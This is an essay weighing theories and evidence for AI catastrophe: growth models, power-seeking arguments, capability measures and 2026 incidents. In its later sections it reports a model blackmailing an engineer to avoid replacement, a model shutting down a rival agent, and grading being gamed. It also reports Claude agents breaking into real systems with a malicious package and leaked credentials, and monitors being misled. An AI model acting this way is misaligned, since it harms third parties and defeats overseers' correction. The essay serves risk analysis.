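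In Burtsev's simulations, the time AI takes to go from human-level to superhuman depends heavily on the feedback parameter a. It takes 72 years without feedback, about 53 years with a at 0.5, about 12 years at 3, and less than six months at 15. The markers for human-level and superhuman AI are arbitrary, and nobody has measured a. Burtsev presents these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

### Estimates on both sides of 1

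The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the number of times software capability doubles by the number of times research effort doubles over the same period. But published growth rates vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) lists estimates that AI software becomes 1.5 to 10 times as efficient each year, depending on the scale and on which parts of development the researchers count. It also cites estimates that staff at leading AI companies doubled or tripled each year. If efficiency grows tenfold while effort doubles, r is about 3.3. If efficiency grows 2.5 times while effort triples, r is about 0.8.

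More careful estimates have the same problem. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the economy, uses a value of about 1.25 from earlier work on fields such as computer vision and computer chess. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They write that their data on both research effort and results are very imperfect. For example, they measured effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field.

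In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to treating all AI progress as a single quantity, because this implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than one of the field's best researchers. He separates efficiency, which determines how much work AI systems can do with a given amount of computing, from capability, which determines how many kinds of research task they can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, the same computers have to spread their work over more tasks. An intelligence explosion therefore needs returns above 1 on both.

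| Estimate | What it covers | Central value | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *GATE* | Several kinds of software | 1.25 | not given |
| Ho and Whitfill | Three fields of AI, separately | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.73–2.09, 0.38–2.71 and 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Tadepalli | Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

Every central estimate in the table is above 1, but four of the five ranges include values below 1. Tadepalli ran many simulations with values drawn from his ranges, and an explosion occurred in 49% of them. That share was zero when efficiency progress was in its slowest fifth and 85% when it was in its fastest fifth.

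The 1941 estimates of critical mass varied more than these estimates of r, but a bomb was possible at almost any value in their range. The value of r that decides the question is in the middle of its estimated range, so the estimates don't settle it. AI companies hold much of the data that would narrow this range, and they publish little of it.

If r is above 1, progress would accelerate at a rate that depends on λ and β. Chan and colleagues average the estimates of Ho and Whitfill to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year of progress at today's rate then takes about five weeks.

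But this calculation depends on λ minus β, and r determines only their ratio. If both exponents were half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold speedup would take about 32 months. Tadepalli points out that the exponents can't be estimated separately from historical data, because software quality has no natural unit. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) modeled the speed and size of such an explosion in more detail. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers.

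### Too few computers for the researchers

The derivation of r leaves out the limited supply of computers, which AI researchers need to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. If AI multiplied the number of researchers a thousandfold while the number of computers stayed the same, most of the new researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

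How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this with the elasticity of substitution, a number that is above 1 if researchers can easily make do with fewer experiments and below 1 if they can't. When it is one half, for example, research output is

output = 1 ÷ (1/L + 1/E),

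where L is the amount of research labor and E the amount of computing for experiments. If both are 1, output is 0.5. If labor rises to 1,000 and computing does not, output is 0.999. A thousand times as many researchers get less than twice as much done.

Below 1, then, more AI labor can't sustain an explosion. An explosion could happen only if each advance made the next so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers would have set it off by themselves. In research, advances have nearly always made the next ones harder. Above 1, an explosion remains possible.

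The data don't yet show which case is right. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited evidence suggests that a software-driven explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, computing power is a much weaker limit. The estimates of r can't settle this because they come from a period when computing power grew rapidly. Some of the progress that researchers attributed to better software may have depended on having more computers, in which case r would be lower with a fixed number of them. Other errors push the estimates down, such as ignoring improvements that developers make to a model after its main training. Tadepalli's 49% accounts only for the computers that run AI researchers, so a shortage of computers for experiments could still prevent an explosion in his successful cases.

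The time each trip around the feedback loop takes also limits growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the "generation time", a term borrowed from nuclear physics. In the smooth equations above, a better AI can start improving its successor at once, and capability becomes infinite at a finite date if r exceeds 1. Actual improvements come in steps, and a large training run can take three months or more. Ord proves that however much each step adds, capability can't become infinite by any finite date unless the generation time shrinks toward zero fast enough. Long training runs might give AI companies time to respond, as delayed neutrons did for Fermi's team, although progress could still be faster than exponential.

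### Has anyone tested the growth theory?

The theory predicts that progress will accelerate by itself once AI systems do nearly all AI research, provided r exceeds 1 and computing is not a bottleneck. AI has not reached that point. Chan and colleagues report that AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work largely on its own, with only broad human supervision, in March 2026 and 26% in August.

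Cunningham and colleagues propose a test that can be applied before full automation. They measure AI capability with an index that combines many benchmarks. On their rough calibration, progress becomes self-sustaining when a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that the effect has been about 9% since coding agents appeared and is increasing. On these estimates, the feedback is real but not yet strong enough to sustain progress by itself. If the effect passed 15% and progress still depended on adding people and computers, the model would be wrong somewhere.

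This has the form of a causal theory because it states a mechanism and a threshold that measurements could contradict, but it lacks measured constants and a successful forecast. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence on returns to research inconclusive and says people should prepare for the possibility anyway.

Even a confirmed theory of growth would not explain how AI causes a catastrophe. The same explosion could produce cures for diseases, and the equations contain no term for the AI systems' goals or how anyone uses them. Rapid growth would make other dangers worse, because people would have less time to notice problems and would understand AI-designed systems less well. But loss of control does not require an explosion. If r turned out to be 0.7, AI could still surpass people over several decades, and people would still have to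 control it.

### Why an AI might seek power

The usual explanation of why AI systems would become dangerous is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and staying in operation. An AI can't cure a disease, win a chess tournament or make paper clips if someone has switched it off. So whatever its goal is, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, unless the goal itself rules out resisting shutdown.

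*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument built on this thesis. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, as King Midas did when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. An AI with a slightly wrong goal will still tend to protect itself and that goal, gather resources and improve its own abilities. When people notice the problem and try to correct the AI, it resists, and it succeeds if it has also become far more capable than they are.

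Alexander Turner and colleagues gave part of this argument a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They studied idealized agents that move between a known set of states. A reward function gives each state a value, and an optimal policy is the way of acting that collects the most reward. Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If the four final states have different values, assigned at random, "off" is the most valuable in a quarter of cases, so staying on is optimal in the other three quarters. If staying on opened up 99 final states, it would be optimal in 99 cases out of 100.

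The theorem extends this to more complicated environments with certain symmetries. Roughly, if one action keeps open all the options that another does, plus some more, then the optimal policy for most reward functions takes the first action. Turner and colleagues call having such options "power." The proof does not require the agent to have emotions or a survival instinct.

However, the theorem is about optimal policies, and nobody builds AI models by calculating an optimal policy. Developers adjust billions of numbers inside a neural network until its behavior scores well in training. The trained network is usually far from optimal, and two networks with equally good scores may behave differently in situations that training didn't cover. Turner has since argued, in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward shapes how a network behaves without necessarily becoming its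 goal. A 2022 follow-up paper extended the theorem to some agents that don't act optimally, but showing that training produces such agents still requires a separate argument.

The theorem's claim about "most" reward functions is another weak point. Three quarters of randomly chosen reward functions may favor staying on, but developers don't choose at random, and they can reward a model for accepting shutdown. A worried reader will answer that training may fail to instill that preference. The real disagreement is about how training works, which the theorem doesn't cover.

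Turner's theorem shows what follows if an AI is good enough at pursuing a fixed goal, but it doesn't show whether trained models become agents like that. Szilard was in a similar position in 1933, when he had the arithmetic of a chain reaction but knew of no element that could sustain one.

Experimenters testing Szilard's idea at least knew what to count. Instrumental convergence is harder to refute. If a model never resists shutdown, a believer can say that it isn't capable enough yet, or that it is hiding its intentions. The theory of deterrence has a similar defect. Instrumental convergence is testable only if someone states in advance how capable a model must be, what goal it has and what it will do to avoid shutdown. Experimenters have begun running such tests on trained models.

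### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is the best-known attempt to cover every step leading to a catastrophe. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The paper is about AI that can plan, understands its situation and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, business and hacking.

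| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 2070, people can build such AI at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build AI that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build AI that would, but that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some AI in use does seek power in this way and causes more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
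| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full multiplication is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5% by 2070. A year after first sharing the report, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%.

This is an event tree like the one for nuclear war, but historians can base the first number in the nuclear tree on a count of past crises. All six of Carlsmith's numbers are judgments, and modest disagreements compound quickly. Giving every premise 50% produces an overall probability of 1.6%, while giving every premise 90% produces 53%.

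Critics on both sides have complained about the multiplication. A skeptic can say that the argument requires six things to go wrong, and that long chains of plausible steps usually fail somewhere. A more worried critic can say that splitting an event into many steps makes it look unlikely, since people seldom give any single step a probability close to 100%. The tree also covers only one kind of disaster, leaving out misuse and futures in which rapid change harms humanity without any AI seeking power.

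A team of risk modelers later turned Carlsmith's premises into an interactive computer model. Users can enter a range for each probability instead of a single number, and the model carries the uncertainty through to the result. It also has a separate measure of expert disagreement, because one expert may give a premise a 15% probability and another 80%. The team noted that disagreement this wide is rare among meteorologists forecasting rain. Users can also give weight to general reasons for doubt, such as the poor record of long-range predictions about technology.

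When the team discussed the model with other researchers, they found steps that needed correcting. The trillion dollars of damage in the fourth premise fits an AI that attacks openly, but not one that gains power quietly through legal business. Whether dangerous AI is easy to build is also a separate question from whether safe AI is hard to build, since careful and careless developers may both exist. As these corrections show, a model like this helps people find out which premise they disagree about, but the probabilities it produces are no better than the ones put into it.

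I would call Carlsmith's argument an outline of a causal theory. It lists the steps in order, and some of them lead to predictions that people can check before any catastrophe. But it doesn't explain how often training produces AI that seeks power, and the third and fourth premises depend on that.

### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who helped correct the argument about the particle collider, wants AI companies to calculate the risk of catastrophe, as Compton is supposed to have done before Trinity. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that he and three students define the Compton constant as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. He says companies have to calculate a percentage, not just feel good about their chances. He hopes a figure agreed on by several companies would create the "political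 will" for global safety rules.

Tegmark's own figure is 90%, assuming that people try to keep control by having weaker, trusted AI systems supervise stronger ones. The stronger system works against its supervisors, and their chance of catching it depends on how much more capable it is than they are. The 90% is therefore conditional on superintelligent AI existing, on its being hostile and on people relying on this method, so it is not the probability that AI will cause human extinction.

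The 1946 calculation about the atmosphere was reassuring because it showed no danger even on pessimistic assumptions. Tegmark and his students also start from a pessimistic assumption, that the AI is hostile, but they find danger. Their result is good evidence that this method of supervision would be unreliable against a much more capable opponent. We learn little from it about how likely such an opponent is, which a company using the figure in a safety decision would still need to find out.

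Michael Nielsen thinks the whole subject is still at the stage of toy models. In *ASI existential risk*, he compares it with climate science in the early twentieth century, when Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about carbon dioxide because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear in the 1950s and 1960s, and the modern consensus came in the 1980s and 1990s. Arrhenius was broadly right long before anyone could show it. Unlike carbon dioxide, though, an AI can make plans, and Nielsen adds that one much more intelligent than people might act decisively in a way they could not have predicted. Some of the uncertainty may therefore remain however good the models become.

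### Misuse has a known mechanism of harm

The candidate theories so far mostly concern loss of control, but people could also use AI to cause a catastrophe. Nielsen's main example is a doomsday cult that asks a superhuman AI to design a pathogen and help release it. The AI has no goals of its own and does exactly what the cult asks.

Existing theory already explains how a pandemic kills people, and epidemics have killed millions. Epidemiologists use a disease's reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, which is much closer to k than r is. Above 1 the outbreak grows, and below 1 it dies out. Epidemiologists estimate this number from data during real outbreaks, and Cowen himself named COVID models as an example of what he wanted. So premise 2 of the objection, that AI catastrophe has no tested causal theory behind it, is false about the mechanism of harm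 for this kind of misuse.

The claim that AI catastrophe lacks a causal theory is closer to true for loss of control. People know what an epidemic does, but nobody has seen an AI permanently take power from humanity, and the theories of growth and goals don't describe how it would do so. A writer can fill the gap with a scenario, such as a hijacked power grid or an engineered disease. If the AI uses a disease, the last step is as well understood as before, but it is still unclear why the AI would want to do this and why nobody could stop it.

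Nielsen argues that people pay too much attention to whether AI will go rogue. He thinks the basic danger is the power that very capable AI would give to whoever directs it, whether a person or the AI itself. With too much focus on rogue AI, people who find it implausible may dismiss existential risk altogether, and people who fear only rogue AI may work on making models obedient, which does nothing to stop people from using those models to cause harm.

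Nielsen's own argument has two large gaps. First, it doesn't establish that a technology that could destroy humanity cheaply is possible. Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that it is, but Nielsen concedes that nobody knows of such a technology yet. Second, it doesn't establish that anyone would use the technology to destroy humanity. Few people want to end the world, and those who do are seldom competent. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them with scientific training, and its leaders tried to bring about an apocalypse. Its attacks killed dozens of people and injured many more, but came nowhere near causing one.

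Nielsen worries that AI would supply the missing competence. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but he doubts this will last, because other people can remove the safeguards or build models without them. He thinks the best reply is that societies have other defenses, including police work and controls on laboratory equipment, and that they usually fix problems as they arise. That reply works if dangerous abilities spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt, which depends on the still unresolved question of how fast AI will improve.

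Even a successful attack might not cause extinction. Epidemic models can estimate how many people would fall ill, but not whether the survivors could keep a society going. Models of nuclear famine have the same limit. The earlier steps are easier to study for misuse than for loss of control, because researchers don't need to know whether the AI model has goals or what they are. They can give the model to one group of people, withhold it from another, and compare how well the two groups do on harmless tasks that use skills similar to those an attack would require.

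## What have experiments and incidents shown about the steps to catastrophe?

Observation can establish that something is dangerous long before anyone can explain why. In 1775 the surgeon Percivall Pott reported that chimney sweeps were unusually prone to cancer of the scrotum, but chemists did not isolate a cancer-causing compound from coal tar until the 1930s. Researchers cannot examine a world that has lost control of AI the way Pott could examine sweeps with cancer, so they have to look for the steps that would lead to it.

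The argument for loss of control depends on four steps. AI systems must be capable enough to evade or overpower people, have aims their makers did not intend, and act on those aims in the world. People must then fail to correct the systems. Carlsmith had to guess at the probability of steps like these, but since 2025 researchers have been able to observe parts of them.

### Tasks that take a person a week

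METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, devised the best-known measure of what AI agents can do, the time horizon. It pays skilled programmers and security specialists to do a set of tasks and times them. It then has an AI agent try each task six times and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent has a one in two chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how hard tasks are, not how long the agent works on them, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

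*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that o3, an OpenAI model, could finish tasks that take a person about 110 minutes, and that models' time horizons, measured this way, had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November 2026, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The faster pace raises yearly growth in the horizon from about 3.3-fold to tenfold.

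A 50% horizon describes an agent's average success across tasks of a given length, so an agent with a week-long horizon may still fail some week-long tasks however many times it tries. METR tested GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, on tasks of roughly that length. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

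METR's original tasks also suit AI agents, because the instructions are clear and a program can check the result. In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor, who with Narayanan had argued against basing policy on extinction forecasts, told reporters he was not surprised.

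Evidence from ordinary work supports the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI, and finds much shorter horizons on real research. At OpenAI, the horizon for 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than an extension of METR's trend implied.

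These results weaken the case for an imminent intelligence explosion, which depends on AI doing research whose value is hard to check. Some evidence points the other way, but outsiders can't examine most of it. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

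Poor judgment is less of a handicap in hacking, where an attack either succeeds or fails. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as its first model to cross the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and exploit them largely by itself. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra found and exploited two such flaws in V8, a Google browser engine, during testing. So AI agents already have one ability a takeover would need. A takeover would probably also require planning far ahead, dealing with people and controlling physical supplies, which look more like the open-ended tasks on which models still lag.

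### Blackmail in a made-up office

Aims are harder to observe than abilities, because researchers see what a model does and have to infer why. One way to study a model's aims is to put it in a situation where its assigned job or its continued operation conflicts with what its makers would want.

In the best-known test of this kind, from 2025, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 fictional emails in which an engineer was about to replace it with another model and was having an affair. In 84% of runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. That was the rate even when the emails described the new model as more capable and sharing Claude's values.

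The scenario was contrived, as critics objected. Anthropic's testers had planted both the threat and the secret, and had left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the 84% figure about how often a model would blackmail somebody in a real office. But the test did show that Anthropic's training had not ruled out blackmail. Engineers similarly bend an aircraft's wing until it snaps to find out where it breaks, although hardly any flight will strain a wing that much.

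The result fits instrumental convergence less well than it seems. A more capable successor with the same values would pursue the model's goal better than the model could, so a model pursuing only that goal should have let the engineer replace it. The blackmail may have had another source, perhaps the many stories in the training data in which a threatened character fights back. Blackmail from that source would be just as harmful, but instrumental convergence would not have predicted it.

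In a later experiment that is a better match, Anthropic had several Claude agents compete for resources and good ratings in a shared workspace, and its model Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. Anthropic had again designed the situation to bring out extreme behavior. Still, partly because of such results, in August 2026 it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (those that act against their makers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* describes both the experiment and the change.

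Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that its Argon model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

Anthropic has found that its models sometimes recognize a test and change their behavior, which weakens both the good and the bad results. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company thinks this may happen more often than researchers can detect. A model that recognizes a test might behave well because it is being watched, or badly because the people in the scenario aren't real. A skeptic who dismisses the blackmail as play-acting therefore can't put much weight on Argon's good conduct, and a worried reader who distrusts the Argon result can't put much weight on the blackmail.

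### Four break-ins that nobody staged

In 2026 several models attacked real computers. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzes four cases, all from exercises that test a model's hacking skill before release. In each exercise, the testers told a Claude model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They said it had no internet access, but didn't specify which computers it was allowed to attack. The model was actually online because of a mistake in the setup, and it was running without the safeguards that normally block hacking.

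| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software, then entered a security firm's database | Part of a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties | A replica of the internet, until it realized otherwise and stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | A real company, but part of the exercise |
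| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Took over a third party's machine and viewed one person's data | Part of the exercise |

The Mythos 5 case worried Anthropic most. The model had read that someone at its fictional target regularly installed a certain software package, which did not yet exist on PyPI, the public library of Python packages. It decided to publish a malicious package there under that name. It needed an email address to register and a phone number to get the email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number and tried credentials for online payment services. It found a free email provider and, about 1,400 actions into the run, published the package.

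Fifteen computers installed the package, probably all belonging to security firms that routinely scan new software, and PyPI removed it within an hour. But one firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the firm's live database.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as close to operational failures, because the models had kept calling the internet a simulation. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, also saw mainly a failure of containment. Anthropic changed its view in September, after its researchers experimented on the transcripts.

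Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the original run, the model had reached that judgment about 1% of the time. The researchers also reran the model from just before it committed to the upload, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns with or without the stronger signs. Only a flat statement that the computer was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22% of those reruns it still looked for a simulated way to upload it.

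Anthropic called the behavior misaligned because it concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to carry on and had been reckless about the harm. The company found no sign in any of the four cases that a model had tried to conceal its actions, worked with other models or pursued a goal beyond the exercise.

Some of this looks like small-scale instrumental convergence. Mythos 5 looked for money and a phone number without being told to, because they would help it finish the exercise. Self-preservation is missing, though. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own exercise impossible, and it tried to quit eight times before it attacked anyone, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

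The models were also pursuing the aim their testers had given them, but they disregarded everyone outside the exercise, which nobody had intended. This falls far short of a plan to take over. But the King Midas argument doesn't require an AI to start with such a plan, only to pursue a badly specified goal with enough ability.

In its first search of 141,006 runs, Anthropic found only six in which a model had broken into real systems, or one in 23,500. That rate understates how often a model misbehaves once it has the opportunity. When Anthropic recreated the situation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. The faulty setup doesn't fully explain the behavior either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorized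 actions.

### Could people have stopped them?

Anthropic was slow to find out. The Opus 4.6 break-in happened in January and the company discovered it in August.

It has since checked whether its newer defenses would have worked. Monitors that can block an action as it happens caught this kind of behavior reliably. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning misled them into treating everything as simulated. The reasoning was biased, and it misled the monitors even though the model had no plan to deceive them.

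Instructions worked, but their effect weakened within a few turns. A reminder to attack only the computers named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in 40% when the model had taken three turns since the reminder.

Newer training seems to help. In the recreated scenarios, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful action about 30% of the time, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which in this case was true. But Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, and its tests before release had not led it to expect anything this serious.

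An AI that people could not correct would have to keep running while they tried to stop it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without the company's permission. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of METR's work, the main finding was that agents could plausibly have started a minimal rogue deployment in February and March 2026, but could not have made it very robust.

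METR staff later reviewed Anthropic's own account of the danger in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that as of July the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and they were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

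Skeptics can fairly cite this low rating, since it comes from people who take catastrophic risk seriously. But the rating depends on the step that is changing fastest. If time horizons grow tenfold in a year, a conclusion based on the limits of July's models will soon be out of date. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rated the catastrophic risk from those models as low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

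In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that a model is severely misaligned across the board without anyone knowing. If one were, the company thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

### Why fission experiments could show more

Experiments and incidents provide good evidence of AI capability in some fields and of harmful action on a small scale. They provide weaker evidence of unintended aims, because the models in the break-ins were still doing their assigned exercise. On failure to correct, the break-ins show that harm can go unnoticed for months, but they include no case in which someone tried to stop a model and couldn't. The worst results were stolen data, deleted records and hijacked accounts. No one has observed how harm of this kind could lead to extinction, and no one could do so safely.

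Before 1945, nuclear physicists had also observed only parts of the process: nuclei splitting, the release of extra neutrons and, from 1942, a slow chain reaction in Chicago. They could work out how the parts would combine because a uranium-235 nucleus behaves the same way in a speck of metal as in a bomb. An accurate measurement of the fission cross-section therefore applied to any quantity of uranium.

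AI experiments don't produce constants like that. In the same set of scenarios, Mythos 5 took harmful action about 80% of the time and the next version about 30%. A single model's rate also depended on how recently someone had reminded it of the rules. Anthropic warns in the *Risk Report* that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. So the rates measured so far can show that a kind of behavior is possible, but nobody can use them to calculate what a far more capable model would do.

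The physicists could also explode a complete bomb in a desert without causing a catastrophe, but a complete test of loss of control would itself be the catastrophe if the AI won. Researchers can run partial tests, for example by having an agent try to copy itself and find resources in a closed network while a team tries to shut it down. An agent that held out for weeks against a competent team would be far stronger evidence for the worried side than the break-ins of 2026. If agents kept losing as they became more capable, that would count against the worried side, unless the agents were underperforming because they had recognized the test.

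## Does the lack of a theory make AI catastrophe less likely?

The theory of how people could lose control of AI is still an outline, and experiments have covered only its early steps. Skeptics conclude from this that nobody can give a trustworthy probability of extinction from AI, or that extinction is unlikely. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first, and someone who accepts the first can't defend the second by quoting a low probability.

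### What could justify a number?

The most careful case for the first conclusion is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that these probabilities rest only on the forecaster's personal judgment, because there are no past cases or theory to base them on.

People have proposed using past cases such as the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things we don't know. They admit that how closely past cases match a new event is a matter of degree. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has argued that even an unprecedented event such as Greece leaving the eurozone belongs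 to wider classes, such as failed negotiations. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction from AI is much less like any past event than a Greek exit would be.

Attempts at a theory have mostly addressed when human-level AI will arrive. Some forecasters, for example, estimate how much computing it would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain. Even if that assumption were right, it would not help to predict whether people could control such AI.

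Asteroid impact, which Narayanan and Kapoor use as an example of a risk that scientists can calculate, differs less from AI risk than it seems to. A forecaster still has to know how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in a footnote that scientists work this out from nuclear test data and some assumptions about how much dust would darken the sky for long enough to ruin agriculture. That calculation resembles the disputed one for nuclear winter, so the asteroid estimate is solid on how likely an impact is but weaker on how much damage it would do.

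A reader of the essay pointed out a clearer difference between asteroids and AI. A forecaster can leave human action out of an asteroid estimate, because people don't cause impacts. But people build AI, so every estimate of its risk depends on an assumption about how hard companies and governments will try to prevent a catastrophe. Two forecasters who agree about the technology can give very different numbers if they make different assumptions about that effort.

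### Could a track record expose exaggeration?

A forecaster with no theory and no past cases can still cite a record of good predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor use a calculation to argue that such a record is weak evidence of skill at predicting rare events.

Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G also knows it but never reports less than 1%, so G gives 1% to an event whose real chance is one in a million. The true probabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. How many predictions would F need to have a 95% chance of outscoring G?

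F can gain an advantage only on the 1% of events that are rarer than 1%. Write ε for G's minimum of 0.01. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, F does better on those events by an amount of the order of ε, so the average advantage over all events is of the order of ε², or one in ten thousand. Luck matters far more than that. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so an average over N events has a random error of √(0.1/N). That error is much smaller than ε² only if N is of the order of

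1/ε⁴ = 10⁸,

which is a hundred million predictions. Under another common rule, the Brier score, the average advantage is only of the order of ε³, and N rises to a trillion.

These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, so luck affects their scores separately. If they answered the same questions, their scores would match on 99% of them and most of the luck would cancel out. F would then need roughly 100,000 questions under either rule, of which about 1,000 would concern events rarer than 1%. About five of those events would happen, whereas G's forecasts imply ten.

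A tester who asked only about rare events could therefore expose G with about a thousand questions. Catching someone who says 1% when the truth is one in a million would take only about 300, because if 300 independent events each had a 1% chance, the probability that none happened would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

So it is possible in principle to detect whether forecasters exaggerate rare risks. But nobody has 300 settled questions that resemble human extinction, and a forecaster who is accurate about rare floods may still be wrong about AI.

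Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the scoring rules push estimates upward. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a number near the top of the range they find plausible. But a high number can also be the right one to report. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. Their overall probability is the average, about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure but about 5,000 times the lower one.

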